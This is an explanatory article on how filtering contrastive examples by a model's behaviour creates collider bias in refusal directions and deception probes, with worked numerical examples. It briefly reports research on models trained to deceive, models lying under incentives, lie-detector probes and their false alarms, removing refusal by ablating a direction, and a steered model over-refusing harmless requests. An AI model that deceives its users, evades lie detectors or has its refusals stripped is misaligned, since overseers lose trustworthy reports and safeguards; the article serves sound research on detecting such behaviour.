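# Selection bias from filtering contrastive examples by what a language model did

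## Contrastive datasets and the point at which behaviour enters them

Filtering contrastive examples by what a language model did can introduce selection bias into research on the model's inner workings. To learn how a model represents a concept such as lying or refusal, researchers usually compare its internal state on two sets of examples, one with the concept and one without. Many first discard the examples on which the model did not behave as planned, such as a harmful request that it answered or a supposed lie in which it told the truth. This filtering can change what else differs between the two sets, and the comparison then picks up something besides the concept. This matters in practice because people hope to use such comparisons to build lie detectors and to switch behaviours on or off.

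### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, which later layers use and modify. This list, called the activation, is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. According to a widely held hypothesis, many concepts correspond to directions in that space, so that moving the activation along a certain vector makes the model treat a text as more harmful, for example. A concept direction is a vector that researchers take to represent a concept.

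To find one, they build a contrastive dataset: two sets of examples meant to differ in one concept. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used 128 harmful instructions (how to break into a secured location, for instance) and 128 harmless ones (describe two benefits of going to college). They ran a chat model on each instruction, recorded the activation at a token just after the instruction's end, and subtracted one average from the other. With $h(x)$ for the activation on example $x$, $D_1$ for the harmful set and $D_0$ for the harmless set, this is

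$$d = \frac{1}{|D_1|}\sum_{x \in D_1} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_0|}\sum_{x \in D_0} h(x)$$

The vector $d$ is the difference-in-means. Arditi and colleagues computed it for every layer and several token positions, then chose one by its effects on the model. In 13 open chat models, removing the component along that vector from all activations reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding the vector made the models refuse harmless ones. With the vector added, one Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

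The main alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict a label. Most probes use logistic regression, which fits weights $w$ and an offset $a$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h(x) + a)$ estimates the probability that $x$ belongs to the first set ($\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1). Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) trained probes of this kind on simple data and then tried them on more realistic cases of deception by Llama 3.3 70B. The weights $w$ also form a direction, but they are fitted to separate the two sets rather than to match the difference between their averages.

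Both methods respond to differences that nobody intended. Suppose, as a simplification, that each activation is a sum: a constant, plus a vector $c$ if the request is harmful, plus a vector $n$ if it contains an alarming word, plus noise. If a share $p_1$ of the harmful requests and a share $p_0$ of the harmless requests contain such a word, the expected difference-in-means is

$$d = c + (p_1 - p_0)\,n$$

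The alarming word drops out only when it is equally common in both sets. Real activations do not add up this neatly, but the effect is easy to produce. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a toy experiment on ten concepts. A mean-based vector scored 0.565 on a steering benchmark when the topics of the examples had their natural proportions. When about 90% of the examples came from one topic, the score fell to 0.306, and the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with that topic's direction (1 would mean they point the same way). Subtracting the known topic component raised the score to 0.583 on the same skewed data. The researchers skewed the topics deliberately, but filtering can also skew them without anyone noticing.

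### Concept, behaviour, incidental feature, filter

Four variables are enough to describe how that happens in the refusal example. Each takes the value 1 or 0.

- $C$ is the concept as the curator sets it: the request is harmful. The curator fixes $C$ when writing or choosing the prompt, before any model reads it.
- $B$ is the behaviour: the model refuses. Nobody knows $B$ until the model has run, and it can differ between models or between two samples from the same model.
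- $N$ is an incidental feature, a property of the examples that is not part of the concept: the request contains an alarming word. "How to kill the lights in my room?" has $N$ without $C$, and a bland question about moving stolen money has $C$ without $N$.
- $S$ is the decision to keep the example or drop it.

Safety training makes $B$ depend on $C$, but it also makes $B$ depend substantially on $N$. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took prompts that eight models had all answered and appended one harm-related word that had no role in the request. Refusal rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. On harmless prompts that the models refused, replacing one word with an innocuous synonym lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an inert word changed it by at most 2 points. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so these figures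 may not apply to frontier systems.

A behaviour filter keeps or drops an example according to what the model did on it, so applying one makes $S$ depend on $B$. Harm and vocabulary both cause refusal, which makes $B$ a collider, and selecting on $B$ can make the two causes statistically dependent in the remaining data.

### What a "refusal direction" may stand for

Arditi and colleagues sorted their prompts by $C$ and named the resulting vector after $B$. They say openly that the name describes a function and that the vector could represent "harm" or "danger" instead. The additive picture shows why the data leave this open. Add a vector $b$ that is present when the model is about to refuse, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the refusal rates on the harmful and harmless sets:

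$$d = c + (r_1 - r_0)\,b + (p_1 - p_0)\,n$$

A well-behaved chat model refuses nearly every harmful request and almost no harmless one, so $r_1 - r_0$ is close to 1 and $d$ contains both $c$ and $b$ at full strength. Adding more prompts of the same kind will not separate $c$ from $b$.

Successful steering also doesn't show whether a direction represents harmfulness or refusal, because a model that mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one will refuse it too. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) examines cases where harmfulness ($C$) and refusal ($B$) disagree, namely harmful prompts that the model accepted and harmless prompts that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by harmfulness, regardless of whether the model refused. At the last token of the chat template (the fixed markers after the instruction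 that open the model's turn), they grouped by refusal. In Llama 2, a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Yet steering Llama 3 with either direction made it refuse harmless instructions, at rates of up to 94% for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction.

Part of that low similarity could come from reading activations at two different tokens. A further test by Zhao and colleagues is harder to explain that way. They appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to which the model should reply "Certainly" or "No". The right reply to a harmless prompt is "No", which is also a refusal word. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction flipped the reply to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". So a vector can produce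 refusals without changing the model's judgment of harm.

A refusal direction can also capture the wording of refusals, because chat models open them with a few stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Sorting examples by whether the model refused therefore also sorts them by first word. Arditi and colleagues guarded against this by excluding candidate directions from the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might merely block the token "I". *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in a task with the answers "entailment" and "contradiction". On contradiction items, the models succeeded when they output "contradiction" and failed when they output "entailment", so a vector built from successes minus failures mostly captured a preference for one answer word.

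### An instruction to lie, an intention to lie, a false statement

In datasets about lying, the curator often sets the concept through an instruction in the prompt, and the behaviour is a false statement in the response. The intention to lie, if the model has one, appears in neither the prompt nor the response, so someone has to infer it.

Models sometimes tell the truth when told to lie, and they sometimes lie without being told to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) finds that some models deceive readily when told to but rarely start on their own, while others deceive as soon as it benefits them. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses a small game where a model knows a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Each trial has separate labels for the true bit, the answer that the task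 prescribes, the letter that encodes this answer, and the answer that the model actually gives. The task determines whether a trial calls for deception, but one has to compare the model's actual answer with the true bit to tell whether that answer was false.

A model can also make a false statement without intending to mislead. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a test in which the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses and adds that a correct answer will help build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the plan, which suggests it was not trying to deceive them. In another case, Gemini had a system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) stating that it was the model Qwen. It kept to this so persistently that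 the prompt seems to have changed what it believed. A curator who grades only for falsehood would count both as lies.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) deliberately leaves intention out of its definition of lying. Under this definition, a model lies when it contradicts what its default assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, even if the model is playing a flat-earther at the time. One advantage is that researchers can check this by sampling.

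Researchers disagree about what probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions detect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) interprets them as detecting intent, attributing 70.6% of the variance in probe performance to the choice of system prompt and 2.5% to the training data. But such pairs don't separate an instruction from the intention it is supposed to create, so the figure is equally consistent with probes that detect the instruction. The experiments in *Position* (2026) give reason to doubt the intent interpretation, because the Apollo probes often raised false alarms on sarcasm, "wrong answers only" games, and prompts to recite or translate somebody else's deceptive line. Apollo Research noted that its probe fired far less on ordinary responses unrelated to deception, and suspected that it partly detects text about deception.

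### The curation pipeline

Most contrastive datasets that involve a behaviour are built through roughly the same sequence of steps, and the model's behaviour can influence nearly every step.

| Step | What the curator does | Where behaviour can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Write prompts | Sets $C$ for each example | If the curator rewrites prompts that failed to produce the behaviour |
| Sample responses | Runs the model, once or many times | $B$ first exists here; nothing drops out yet |
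| Grade | A person or a second model labels each response | If the grade replaces the label that the curator wrote |
| Drop | Removes examples with the wrong grade | Directly: this is the behaviour filter |
| Fill gaps | Supplies new prompts or ready-made responses | The model's failures determine which examples need filling |
| Extract activations | Records and averages $h(x)$ | Through the response text, if the average covers response tokens |

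Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, filtered responses by behaviour to find directions for 275 characters that a model can play. For each character, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. A second language model judged whether each response played the role fully, somewhat or not at all. They discarded the responses that did not play the role, kept a role if either of the other two grades had at least ten responses, and averaged the activations over all response tokens. A vector can therefore in principle rest on less than 1% of the model's responses for a role, and those responses may be unusual.

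The rule for dropping examples varies between papers. *Neural Transparency* (2025) keeps a response to a prompt that asks for a trait if the judge scores it above 50, and a response to the opposite prompt if it scores below 50. This is a consistency filter, which keeps an example only if the behaviour matches its label. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses a threshold of 50 out of 100 for the trait and a second threshold for coherence, so poorly written responses can also be dropped.

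Von Klinski and colleagues let model behaviour influence their dataset earlier, while the prompts were still being written. They had Claude Opus 4.8 study the failures in each batch and propose new questions, and new persona prompts where necessary, until 100 balanced pairs had passed the judge or ten rounds had brought no improvement. The prompts themselves therefore depend on what the models would do, and readers cannot detect this from a count of dropped examples. They also kept a question only if all three of their models passed on it, so a failure by Gemma could remove a question from Llama's data.

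Researchers usually fill gaps with off-policy text, which the model under study did not produce under the prompt in question. In von Klinski and colleagues' data, the system prompt alone perfectly predicted whether a response was true. To break this link, they inserted truthful responses from the default assistant under the persona prompt, as if the model had written them there. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) avoids sampling by appending a matching or a non-matching answer to the same multiple-choice prompt. The model's behaviour therefore cannot affect which examples are selected, but the activations come from an answer that the model did not generate.

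### Why curators filter

Dropping examples because of what the model did seems reasonable on its face. Smith and colleagues argue that evaluating a deception detector requires examples that can be confidently labelled as deceptive or honest. An example in the "lie" set on which the model told the truth looks like a labelling error, and labelling errors do damage. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) tests this by corrupting a growing share of the pairs in sets of 1,000 contrastive pairs. When the corrupt pairs came from another behaviour, steering toward the intended behaviour tended to get worse, and the vector became biased toward the other behaviour.

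Randomly swapping the two members of some pairs shortens the expected difference-in-means vector but keeps its direction, as long as fewer than half the pairs are swapped. If a share $q$ of the pairs is swapped, each swapped pair contributes $-d$ on average instead of $d$, so the expected vector is $(1 - 2q)\,d$.

If the label records the instruction, the truthful example in the "lie" set is labelled correctly, and the model did not comply. If it records the behaviour, the label is wrong, and dropping the example is an improvement because a consistency filter pushes $r_1$ to 1 and $r_0$ to 0, which gives $b$ its full weight in the difference-in-means. Arditi and colleagues also filtered prompts by a refusal score.

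After filtering, $C$ and $B$ agree on every remaining example, so training a probe to predict one gives the same probe as training it to predict the other. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing and uses the secret-bit game to show how badly it can mislead. In that game, the true bit and the prescribed answer coincide on all ally trials. For a Gemma 2 9B model trained to deceive rivals, a truth probe fitted only on ally trials ranked almost every rival trial the wrong way round (a score of 0.006, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while a probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so separating the labels may not account for the whole gain.

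In the refusal example, a consistency filter also changes $p_1$ and $p_0$, because the alarming word influenced which requests the model refused.

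## Selecting on a common effect creates a correlation

The shift in $p_1$ and $p_0$ is a form of a bias that Joseph Berkson described in hospital records in 1946. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) argued that various selection biases in epidemiology have essentially the same structure, in which the analyst conditions on a common effect of two variables. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases where it has a certain value, which is what a filter does to a dataset.

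### Chains, forks and colliders

Three variables can connect in three basic ways, which the tutorial *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* calls chain, fork and collider. They differ in what happens when someone conditions on the middle variable.

In a chain, $X \to M \to Y$, the first variable affects the second and the second affects the third. An alarming word might raise a model's estimate of how harmful a request is, and a high estimate might make it refuse. The word and the refusal then tend to occur together, but among requests with the same estimate the word makes no further difference. The middle variable is a mediator. (Holding a mediator fixed can remove signal that belongs to the target, which is the mistake called overcontrol.)

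In a fork, $X \leftarrow M \to Y$, one variable causes the other two. For example, a request about weapons is more likely than average to be harmful and to contain the word "gun", so harm and the word are correlated. If the topic is the only link between them, the correlation disappears among requests on the same topic.

In a collider, $X \to M \leftarrow Y$, by contrast, two causes that may be unrelated in the population can become correlated once somebody conditions on their common effect. *Endogenous Selection Bias* (Elwert and Winship, 2014) illustrates this with a Hollywood example, which the lecture notes *Covariates* summarise. Suppose that talent and beauty are unrelated and that each helps a person become a successful actor. A successful actor who lacks one trait must then have the other. Neither trait affects the other, so the correlation comes entirely from leaving out the people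 who failed.

Randomising or balancing the data beforehand does not prevent this. UC Davis' *Chapter 8*, a set of teaching notes on a causal inference textbook, gives the example of a randomised trial of folic acid in pregnancy. Randomisation makes the treatment independent of everything else, but the treatment and cardiac malformations both affect whether a pregnancy ends in a live birth. An analysis of live births alone therefore finds an association between treatment and malformations even if the treatment has no effect on them. Similarly, if a curator balances vocabulary across harmful and harmless prompts and then filters by refusal, the filtering can create a correlation between vocabulary and harmfulness.

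### The refusal example under a consistency filter

Under a consistency filter, these arrows connect the variables of the refusal example:

$$C \to B \leftarrow N, \qquad C \to S \leftarrow B$$

The filter keeps a prompt when $B = C$, so $S$ depends on both. There is no arrow from $N$ to $S$, and the curator may never have thought about vocabulary, but $N$ still affects $S$ through $B$.

Suppose a curator writes 4,000 prompts, 1,000 for each combination of $C$ and $N$, so the two variables are independent and each equals 1 with probability 1/2. The model refuses 95% of the harmful prompts that contain an alarming word and 60% of those that don't. For harmless prompts, the rates are 30% and 1%. These rates are invented, but the alarming word raises refusals by 35 percentage points for harmful prompts and 29 for harmless ones, both within the range of 10 to 49 points that Zhang, Zandsalimy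 and Sushmita measured.

| Prompt | Refusal rate | Keep probability | Kept out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming | 0.95 | 0.95 | 950 |
| Harmful, plain | 0.60 | 0.60 | 600 |
| Harmless, alarming | 0.30 | 0.70 | 700 |
| Harmless, plain | 0.01 | 0.99 | 990 |

The filter keeps 3,240 prompts, or 81%. Alarming words now appear in 950 of 1,550 harmful prompts (61.3%) and 700 of 1,690 harmless ones (41.4%). Both shares were 50% before filtering. The odds ratio, which is the odds of an alarming word in the harmful set divided by the odds in the harmless set, rose from 1 to $(950/600)/(700/990) = 2.24$.

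The correlation is positive here but negative in the Hollywood example because the two selections discard different cases. The Hollywood selection leaves out people who lack both traits. The consistency filter mostly discards prompts whose vocabulary doesn't match their label. Of the 760 dropped prompts, 400 are harmful but plainly worded, and 300 are harmless but alarmingly worded. Those 700 prompts were the best evidence in the dataset that harm and vocabulary are different things.

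### The effect on a direction and on a probe

In the additive picture introduced earlier, the activation is

$$h = C\,u + N\,v + \text{noise}$$

where $u$ is the vector for harmfulness and $v$ the vector for alarming vocabulary (the vectors $c$ and $n$ of the earlier formula, renamed so that they don't look like values of $C$ and $N$). The filter has moved $p_1 - p_0$ from 0 to $0.613 - 0.414$, so the expected difference-in-means is

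$$d = u + 0.199\,v$$

On the unfiltered prompts it would have been $u$. The filter also raises the weight of the refusal vector $b$, which is left out here, from 0.62 to 1. The 0.62 is the difference between the model's refusal rates on the harmful prompts (77.5%) and the harmless ones (15.5%).

The effect of a weight of 0.199 depends on the size of $v$. If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and equally long, $d$ points about 11 degrees away from $u$, which would be small enough for many applications. If the model represents vocabulary three times as strongly as harm, the angle is about 31 degrees. A detector that scores prompts by their projection onto $d$ would then react 1.8 times as strongly to an alarming word as to actual harm.

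A trained probe behaves differently, because it can give less weight to a feature that varies a lot within each set. A linear discriminant, a close relative of logistic regression, shows this most simply. Its weights are $w = \Sigma^{-1} d$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within the sets. Suppose again that $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, and that the noise has variance $\tau^2$ in every direction. Within each set some prompts contain an alarming word and others do not, which gives $N$ a variance of about 0.24. Along $v$, the activations therefore vary by $\tau^2 + 0.24\,|v|^2$, against only $\tau^2$ along $u$. Up to an overall scale,

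$$w = u + 0.199\,\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 0.24\,|v|^2}\,v$$

With $|u| = |v| = 1$, the weight on $v$ is 0.16 when $\tau = 1$, 0.10 when $\tau = 0.5$ and 0.008 when $\tau = 0.1$. When $\tau = 0.1$, the harmful and harmless prompts lie ten standard deviations apart along $u$, so the probe can predict harmfulness almost perfectly from that direction, and vocabulary adds almost nothing. When $\tau = 1$, they lie only one standard deviation apart, so the label is less certain and an alarming word is useful evidence. A probe therefore uses $N$ mainly when $N$ helps to predict the label beyond what the rest of the activation reveals.

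The same reasoning applies to logistic regression, but regularisation, the usual penalty on large weights, complicates it. The penalty shrinks the weight on $u$, which leaves part of the label unexplained, and a correlated feature can explain some of that part. So even a probe trained on cleanly separable data may respond slightly to vocabulary.

At the opposite extreme, the filter leaves no counterexamples. Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey (2020), in *Latent Adversarial Debiasing*, marked each training image of a handwritten digit with a pixel whose position encoded the correct class. Early in training, the gradients that update the network were stronger for the rest of the image, but after about 230 steps the marked pixels dominated, and accuracy on test images was no better than chance. The experiment used a deep network rather than a linear probe. In the running example, by contrast, 1,300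 of the 3,240 kept prompts still have vocabulary that disagrees with their label, and a probe can learn from these that vocabulary is unreliable.

Probes do not necessarily give better concept directions. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared classifier weights with a vector that, for a yes-or-no concept, reduces to the difference-in-means. They inserted artificial concepts such as a timestamp into images, so they knew the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on three datasets, the mean-based vector pointed closer to that direction, although the classifier separated the two sets better. A classifier adjusts its weights to cancel out variation that would make the two sets harder to separate, and this can pull the weights away from the concept direction even when nothing else correlates with the label.

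But the advantage of the mean-based vector depends on the unwanted signals being unrelated to the label, and filtering by behaviour makes them related. After filtering, the difference-in-means contains the full $0.199\,v$, however clearly the model represents harm. A probe picks up less of it when the harm signal is clear, though its weights may still be a poor choice for steering.

### The odds-ratio rule

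The calculation works for any filter. Let $k(c, n)$ be the keep probability for prompts with $C = c$ and $N = n$. The share of each combination among the kept prompts is its original share times its keep probability, divided by the overall share kept:

$$P(C = c, N = n \mid S = 1) = \frac{P(C = c, N = n)\;k(c, n)}{P(S = 1)}$$

In the odds ratio, $P(S = 1)$ appears twice above the line and twice below it, so it cancels. What remains is

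$$\text{OR}_{\text{kept}} = \text{OR}_{\text{original}} \times \frac{k(1,1)\,k(0,0)}{k(1,0)\,k(0,1)}$$

In the running example, the second factor is $0.95 \times 0.99 / (0.60 \times 0.70) = 2.24$. Refusal no longer appears explicitly in the formula. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016) make the general point in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* that once the effects of the two causes on selection are known, the steps in between add no information. A curator can therefore calculate the factor from the four keep probabilities without a theory of why the model refuses.

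If $C$ and $N$ start out independent, the filter creates no correlation exactly when $k$ factorises, meaning that $k(c, n) = f(c)\,g(n)$ for some functions $f$ and $g$. If $k$ factorises, the factor equals 1 because $f(1)$, $f(0)$, $g(1)$ and $g(0)$ each appear once in its numerator and once in its denominator. Conversely, if all four keep probabilities are positive and the factor equals 1, then $f(c) = k(c, 0)$ and $g(n) = k(0, n)/k(0, 0)$ reproduce all four probabilities.

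This condition is more precise than the usual warning against selecting on a collider. A filter creates no correlation if it drops prompts at random, by $C$ alone or by $N$ alone. Keep probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 also create none, even though both variables strongly affect which prompts are kept, because $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.6 \times 0.6$. The correlation appears when the word changes the keep probability by a different ratio in the two sets. In the running example, the word multiplies it by 1.58 among harmful prompts and by 0.71 among harmless ones. Someone who knew these probabilities could reverse the shift by weighting each kept prompt by $1/k$.

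Real prompts are seldom balanced before filtering, because people who ask for harmful things tend to use harmful-sounding words. Suppose alarming words appeared in 60% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones before filtering, with the same keep probabilities. Filtering would raise the odds ratio from 6 to 13.4, again by a factor of 2.24, and the weight on $v$ from 0.40 to 0.55. When $C$ and $N$ are already correlated, a factorising filter doesn't change the odds ratio but can still change $p_1 - p_0$, the weight on $v$ in the difference-in-means. Such a filter is therefore guaranteed to add no bias to the direction only for features that were balanced before filtering.

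### Size and sign

Nguyen and colleagues give exact formulas for binary variables whose two causes are independent before selection. With $\pi$ for the share of prompts that contain an alarming word, and $K_1$ and $K_0$ for the overall share kept in the harmful and harmless sets, their result for the difference in shares is

$$p_1 - p_0 = \frac{\pi(1 - \pi)}{K_1 K_0}\,\bigl[k(1,1)\,k(0,0) - k(1,0)\,k(0,1)\bigr]$$

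In the running example, $\pi = 0.5$, $K_1 = 0.775$ and $K_0 = 0.845$, so the formula gives 0.199, as before. It also shows that a rare feature distorts the direction less. If only 10% of the prompts contained an alarming word, the odds ratio would still be 2.24, but the weight on $v$ would fall to 0.077.

The bracket determines the sign, which is not always what one would guess from the direction of the two effects. Nguyen and colleagues adapt two examples from Berkson in which diabetes and gallbladder inflammation are unrelated in the population and each makes hospital admission more likely. In the first, the admission rates are 0.41% for people with neither disease, 0.56% with diabetes only, 0.45% with gallbladder inflammation only and 0.93% with both. Having both raises the chance of admission by more than the two separate effects multiplied together, and the odds ratio among patients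 is about 1.5. In the second, the rates in the same order are 0.5%, 5.5%, 3.0% and 10.2%. Having both raises the chance of admission by less than the product of the separate effects, and the formula gives an odds ratio of about 0.31.

They prove two general results about the sign of the correlation. If each cause raises the chance of selection whatever the value of the other, the correlation is negative among the selected cases, the rejected cases, or both. In an extreme example, every party guest who had the flu or ate a tainted sandwich developed a fever. Of the 100 guests, 50 ate a sandwich and 10 had the flu, and having the flu was independent of eating a sandwich. Among the feverish guests, all five who didn't eat a sandwich had the flu, compared with five of the 50 who did.

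The second result covers cases where one cause raises the chance of selection at one value of the other cause and lowers it at its other value. The correlation between the causes then has opposite signs among the selected and the rejected cases. In the refusal example, an alarming word raises the probability of keeping a harmful prompt from 0.60 to 0.95 and lowers the probability of keeping a harmless one from 0.99 to 0.70. Among the dropped prompts, the alarming word therefore appears in only 11% of the harmful ones but 97% of the harmless ones.

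Many incidental features are a matter of degree, such as the length of a prompt or how alarming it sounds overall. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, extend the rule to these. They write the keep probability as

$$\log k = \delta_0 + \delta_1 C + \delta_2 N + \delta_3\,CN$$

When $\delta_3 = 0$, $k$ factorises. For a binary $N$, selection multiplies the odds ratio by $e^{\delta_3}$, so $\delta_3$ is 0.81 in the running example. If $N$ is normally distributed with variance $s^2$ within each set, selection changes the gap between the two set means by $\delta_3 s^2$. Suppose an alarm score has a standard deviation of 1 within each set, and each extra point multiplies the keep probability by 1.2 in the harmful set and by 0.9 in the harmless set. Then $\delta_3 = \log(1.2/0.9) = 0.29$, and the filter raises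 the harmful mean by 0.29 standard deviations relative to the harmless mean. The model is only approximate here, because a keep probability cannot exceed 1. However, in simulations with a binary first variable, Gkatzionis and colleagues found that the fitted $\delta_3$ still tracked the size of the bias when selection followed a different formula.

### Why a consistency filter favours features that agree with the label

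Although the sign can go either way for selection in general, it is predictable for a consistency filter and a feature that pushes behaviour the same way in both sets. With $r(c, n)$ for the refusal rate, the filter's keep probabilities are

$$k(1, n) = r(1, n), \qquad k(0, n) = 1 - r(0, n)$$

The factor in the odds-ratio rule becomes

$$\frac{r(1,1)}{r(1,0)} \times \frac{1 - r(0,0)}{1 - r(0,1)}$$

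If the feature makes refusal more likely in both sets, both fractions and their product exceed 1. The feature becomes more common among harmful prompts and less common among harmless ones, so $v$ enters the direction with a positive weight. If the feature makes refusal less likely, as a polite academic framing might, both fractions fall below 1 and $v$ enters with a negative weight. Steering along the direction would then also push the model away from its representation of academic framing. In both cases, the filter correlates the feature with the label whose behaviour it promotes. This happens for every such feature at once, including those nobody has identified.

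Over-refusal alone can skew the dataset, because only one of the two fractions has to change. Suppose a model refuses every harmful prompt and still refuses harmless prompts at rates of 0.30 with an alarming word and 0.01 without one. The curator loses no harmful prompts, so half of them still contain an alarming word, as designed. In the harmless set, that share falls to 41.4%, which puts a weight of 0.086 on $v$.

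The correlation could have either sign for features that make the model more accurate, such as clear wording. Clear wording might raise refusals of harmful prompts and lower refusals of harmless ones, so the filter would favour it in both sets. The correlation would then depend only on the difference between the two effects (measured as ratios), which could be close to zero.

### When the bias is negligible

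If a model nearly always behaves as labelled, the filter removes few prompts. Suppose the probability of being kept is 0.99 for harmful alarming prompts, 0.97 for harmful plain ones, 0.98 for harmless alarming ones and 0.99 for harmless plain ones. The odds ratio is then 1.03. Alarming words appear in 50.5% of the kept harmful prompts and 49.7% of the kept harmless ones. This difference of 0.8 percentage points would have no noticeable effect in any application unless $v$ is very much larger than $u$.

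The number of dropped prompts alone sets a limit on the bias. In the worst case, every dropped harmful prompt is plain and every dropped harmless prompt is alarming. If half the prompts in each set contain an alarming word at first, and the curator drops shares $\delta_1'$ and $\delta_0'$ of the harmful and harmless sets (each at most one half), then

$$p_1 - p_0 \;\le\; \frac{0.5}{1 - \delta_1'} - \frac{0.5 - \delta_0'}{1 - \delta_0'}$$

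The limit is 0.018 near the ceiling, where filtering drops 2% and 1.5%, and 0.237 in the running example, where it drops 22.5% and 15.5%. The example's actual value, 0.199, is close to the limit because the invented refusal rates make vocabulary the main reason prompts of either label fail. A feature less related to refusal would shift much less at the same retention rate.

The limit applies to the difference-in-means and is less reassuring for a probe when the feature is rare. If 10 out of 1,000 harmless prompts contain an alarming word and the model refuses all 10, the filter keeps 99% of the set, and the share of harmless prompts with an alarming word falls by only one percentage point. But the probe's training set then contains no harmless prompts with an alarming word, so no example penalizes the probe for classifying prompts as harmful because they contain one.

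Whether a given dataset is near the ceiling should be measured, because people tend to underestimate selection bias. In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) dispute the common assumption in population health research that selection distorts estimates of how common something is but barely affects estimates of how two things are associated. Readers can easily make the same assumption about a contrastive dataset when they learn that 81% of the prompts survived filtering.

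Small datasets also have chance imbalances. With 128 prompts in each set, as in Arditi and colleagues' experiment, and alarming words in half of all prompts, sampling alone gives the difference in shares a standard deviation of about 0.06. A bias of 0.008 is small compared with that noise, while a bias of 0.199 is about three times that standard deviation. Collecting more prompts shrinks the chance imbalance towards zero, but the difference that the filter creates stays at 0.199.

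## How other filtering and labelling rules change the direction

A curator who has run the model on all 4,000 prompts could instead keep only those it refused, or only those it answered. They could also ignore the harmful and harmless labels and sort the prompts by whether the model refused them. Each rule gives a different direction from the same prompts and model.

Comparing the rules requires a term for the model's refusal state:

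$$h = C\,u + N\,v + B\,w + \text{noise}$$

Here $w$ is the refusal vector $b$ from the first section, not the probe weights above. In a difference-in-means, the weight on each vector is the average of its variable in one set minus its average in the other.

Suppose the curator keeps only refused prompts. The model refuses 950 + 600 = 1,550 harmful prompts, and 61.3% of them contain an alarming word. It refuses 300 + 10 = 310 harmless prompts, and 96.8% of those contain one. The weight on $v$ is therefore $0.613 - 0.968 = -0.355$. Since $B = 1$ for every remaining prompt, $w$ cancels.

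If the curator instead sorts by behaviour alone, the two sets are the 1,860 refused prompts and the 2,140 answered ones. Of these, 1,550 of the refused prompts (83.3%) and 450 of the answered ones (21.0%) are harmful, so the weight on $u$ is 0.623. Alarming words appear in 1,250 of the refused prompts (67.2%) and 750 of the answered ones (35.0%), so the weight on $v$ is 0.322. The weight on $w$ is 1.

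| Rule | Prompts used | Difference-in-means | Cosine with $u$ | Cosine with $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4,000 | $u + 0.62w$ | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Consistency filter | 3,240 | $u + 0.199v + w$ | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Refused examples only | 1,860 | $u - 0.355v$ | 0.94 | 0 |
| Answered examples only | 2,140 | $u - 0.303v$ | 0.96 | 0 |
| Labelled by behaviour alone | 4,000 | $0.623u + 0.322v + w$ | 0.51 | 0.82 |

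The cosines assume that the three vectors are perpendicular and equally long. None of the rules isolates $u$ or $w$. The two single-behaviour filters come closest to $u$ because they remove the refusal vector completely (which is overcontrol if refusal belongs to the target), but they bring in vocabulary with a negative sign. If $v$ is three times as long as $u$, their cosines with $u$ fall to 0.68 and 0.74, below the 0.85 the curator would get without filtering.

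### Why the weight on vocabulary changes sign

An alarming word makes refusal more likely in both sets, yet among refused prompts it is evidence that the request is harmless. The model refuses only 10 of the 1,000 harmless prompts without an alarming word, but 300 of the 1,000 with one. So when it refuses a harmless prompt, the prompt almost certainly contains an alarming word. The model usually refuses harmful prompts even without one. As a result, 76% of refused prompts with an alarming word are harmful, compared with 98% of those without one.

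The same thing happens among answered prompts. Of the 450 harmful prompts that the model answered, 400 were plainly worded, so alarming words appear in 11.1% of them, compared with 41.4% of the harmless prompts it answered.

The consistency filter keeps refused harmful prompts, of which 61.3% are alarming, and answered harmless prompts, of which 41.4% are, so the harmful-minus-harmless difference is positive. The difference is negative if we keep only refusals (61.3% of harmful prompts and 96.8% of harmless ones are alarming) or only answers (11.1% and 41.4%). The model and its refusal rates are the same in all three cases.

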